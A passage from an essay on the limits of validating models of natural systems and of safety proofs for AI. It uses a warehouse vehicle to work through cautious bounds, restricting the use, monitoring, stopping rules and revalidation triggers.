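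The argument is older than the debate about AI. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, concluded that nobody can validate a model of a natural system, because such systems are never closed and something outside the model can always affect them. Different models can also produce the same results. In Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan's example of a simple machine, many combinations of efficiency and friction did so. A successful prediction therefore confirms a model only partially. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some modellers considered validation essential and others impossible.

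Part of this disagreement is about what "validation" means. Oreskes and colleagues are right that observations can't establish that a model is true. But NASA uses the word for something less demanding, determining how accurate a model is for its intended uses, and engineers can often do that. It is harder to know whether they can do it well enough to support a very strong guarantee. There are three main replies to the sceptics, and each works for some systems.

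**Use cautious bounds.** Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model doesn't have to predict what people will do. It can allow a whole range of behaviour, and the proof then has to cover all of it. For the vehicle on a wet floor, with the person first detected 1.5 m ahead, this gives:

| What the model lets people do | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| Stand still | 1.70 m/s |
| Walk toward the vehicle at up to 1 m/s | 0.94 m/s |
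| Run toward it at up to 3 m/s | 0.33 m/s |

Checking these rows doesn't require a theory of psychology, but a company might not want a vehicle that moves at 0.33 m/s. The method works if experts know the limits of what can happen and the machine is still useful in the worst case. It is much less helpful with a new molecule, because experts may not know any limit on the harm the molecule could do, and a sufficiently cautious model would reject every molecule.

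**Restricting the use.** Steve Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's essay that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Johnson and Butler had given similar advice for aircraft in *Design for Validation*, including avoiding designs whose reliability depends directly on quantities nobody can measure. Omohundro's reply is strong for a fenced vehicle or a chip that must not leak a secret key.

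The case for relying on a proof is weaker when the claim concerns the world outside the program. Another commenter granted that people could prove that a program behaves as specified, but asked how they could prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. They would need a model of every server it might contact. An AI system with open-ended internet access raises this problem constantly.

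Omohundro also argued that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday life. A third commenter answered that engineers don't derive their models from those laws, but use different approximations for different problems and overbuild their systems to suppress the effects they can't model. That seems a fair description of engineering, and it means that much of the reliability Omohundro attributes to physics comes from safety margins.

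**Monitoring the model** works when the system can detect a problem and respond before it fully develops, and when there is a safe state to return to. A warehouse vehicle often meets both conditions. The release of a harmful organism meets neither, because even an accurate alarm afterwards can't reverse it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is inconclusive because a plan needs accurate predictions only about the events it depends on, while a safety proof has to cover every relevant way of causing harm. An AI system's model might also be accurate but impossible for people to audit.

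These replies can justify limiting where and how quickly an AI system acts, and requiring a person's approval for some actions, but they don't justify a guarantee that a system acting freely in society will fail at most once in a billion hours, or anything close to it.

### When to stop, and when to start again

A team can always make one more test, so it should agree on a stopping rule before it starts. It can reasonably stop when every recorded doubt has one of these outcomes:

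- New evidence has answered it.
- A restriction on the use avoids it, and somebody enforces the restriction.
- A monitor would detect the problem in time, and the team has tested the fallback.
- A named person with the authority to do so has accepted the risk in writing.

If a doubt with serious consequences has none of these outcomes, the vehicle shouldn't run, however much the team has already spent. The team should ask whether any affordable test could still change the decision. An afternoon of tests with hydraulic oil could change it, but another test stop on a dry floor almost certainly couldn't.

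The manager's decision might then read: "The vehicle may run at 1.7 m/s in fenced aisles 1 to 3 and at 0.9 m/s in aisle 4, where people walk. It may not use the ramp. Staff will inspect the fenced aisles for oil every morning. This approval ends after twelve months or at the next change of tyres." The 0.9 m/s limit still does not cover someone who steps out from behind a shelf less than 1.5 m ahead, so the manager would have to accept that risk explicitly or keep the vehicle out of aisle 4.

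NASA requires developers to record in advance which changes to the real system would make a model obsolete. For the vehicle, the list could look like this:

| Change | What the team should repeat |
|---|---|
| New tyres, brakes or floor coating | Stopping tests in the worst conditions |
| A heavier load, a higher speed or a new aisle | Expert review of the conditions, then the tests |
| New controller software | Conformance checks and measurements of reaction time |
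| An edited assumption or definition | Consistency checks, the proof, and expert review of the edit |
| A change in how people behave near the vehicle | Observation of the aisles and review of the assumptions about people |
| A monitor alarm, a near miss or an unusually long stop | Every check that depends on the assumption in doubt |
| A reported fault in a similar system | The matching entries in the assumption register |

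Changes in people's behaviour are easy to miss because nobody orders or installs them. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers becoming more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Warehouse workers could likewise start walking in front of the vehicle because it has always stopped.

Software updates call for particular caution, even when they repair a known fault. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make a system. Hours of operation before an update count fully as evidence of reliability only if the team has good reason to believe the update added no new fault. After any of these changes, the vehicle should run only within limits that the remaining evidence supports, or stay parked until the team has repeated the checks.
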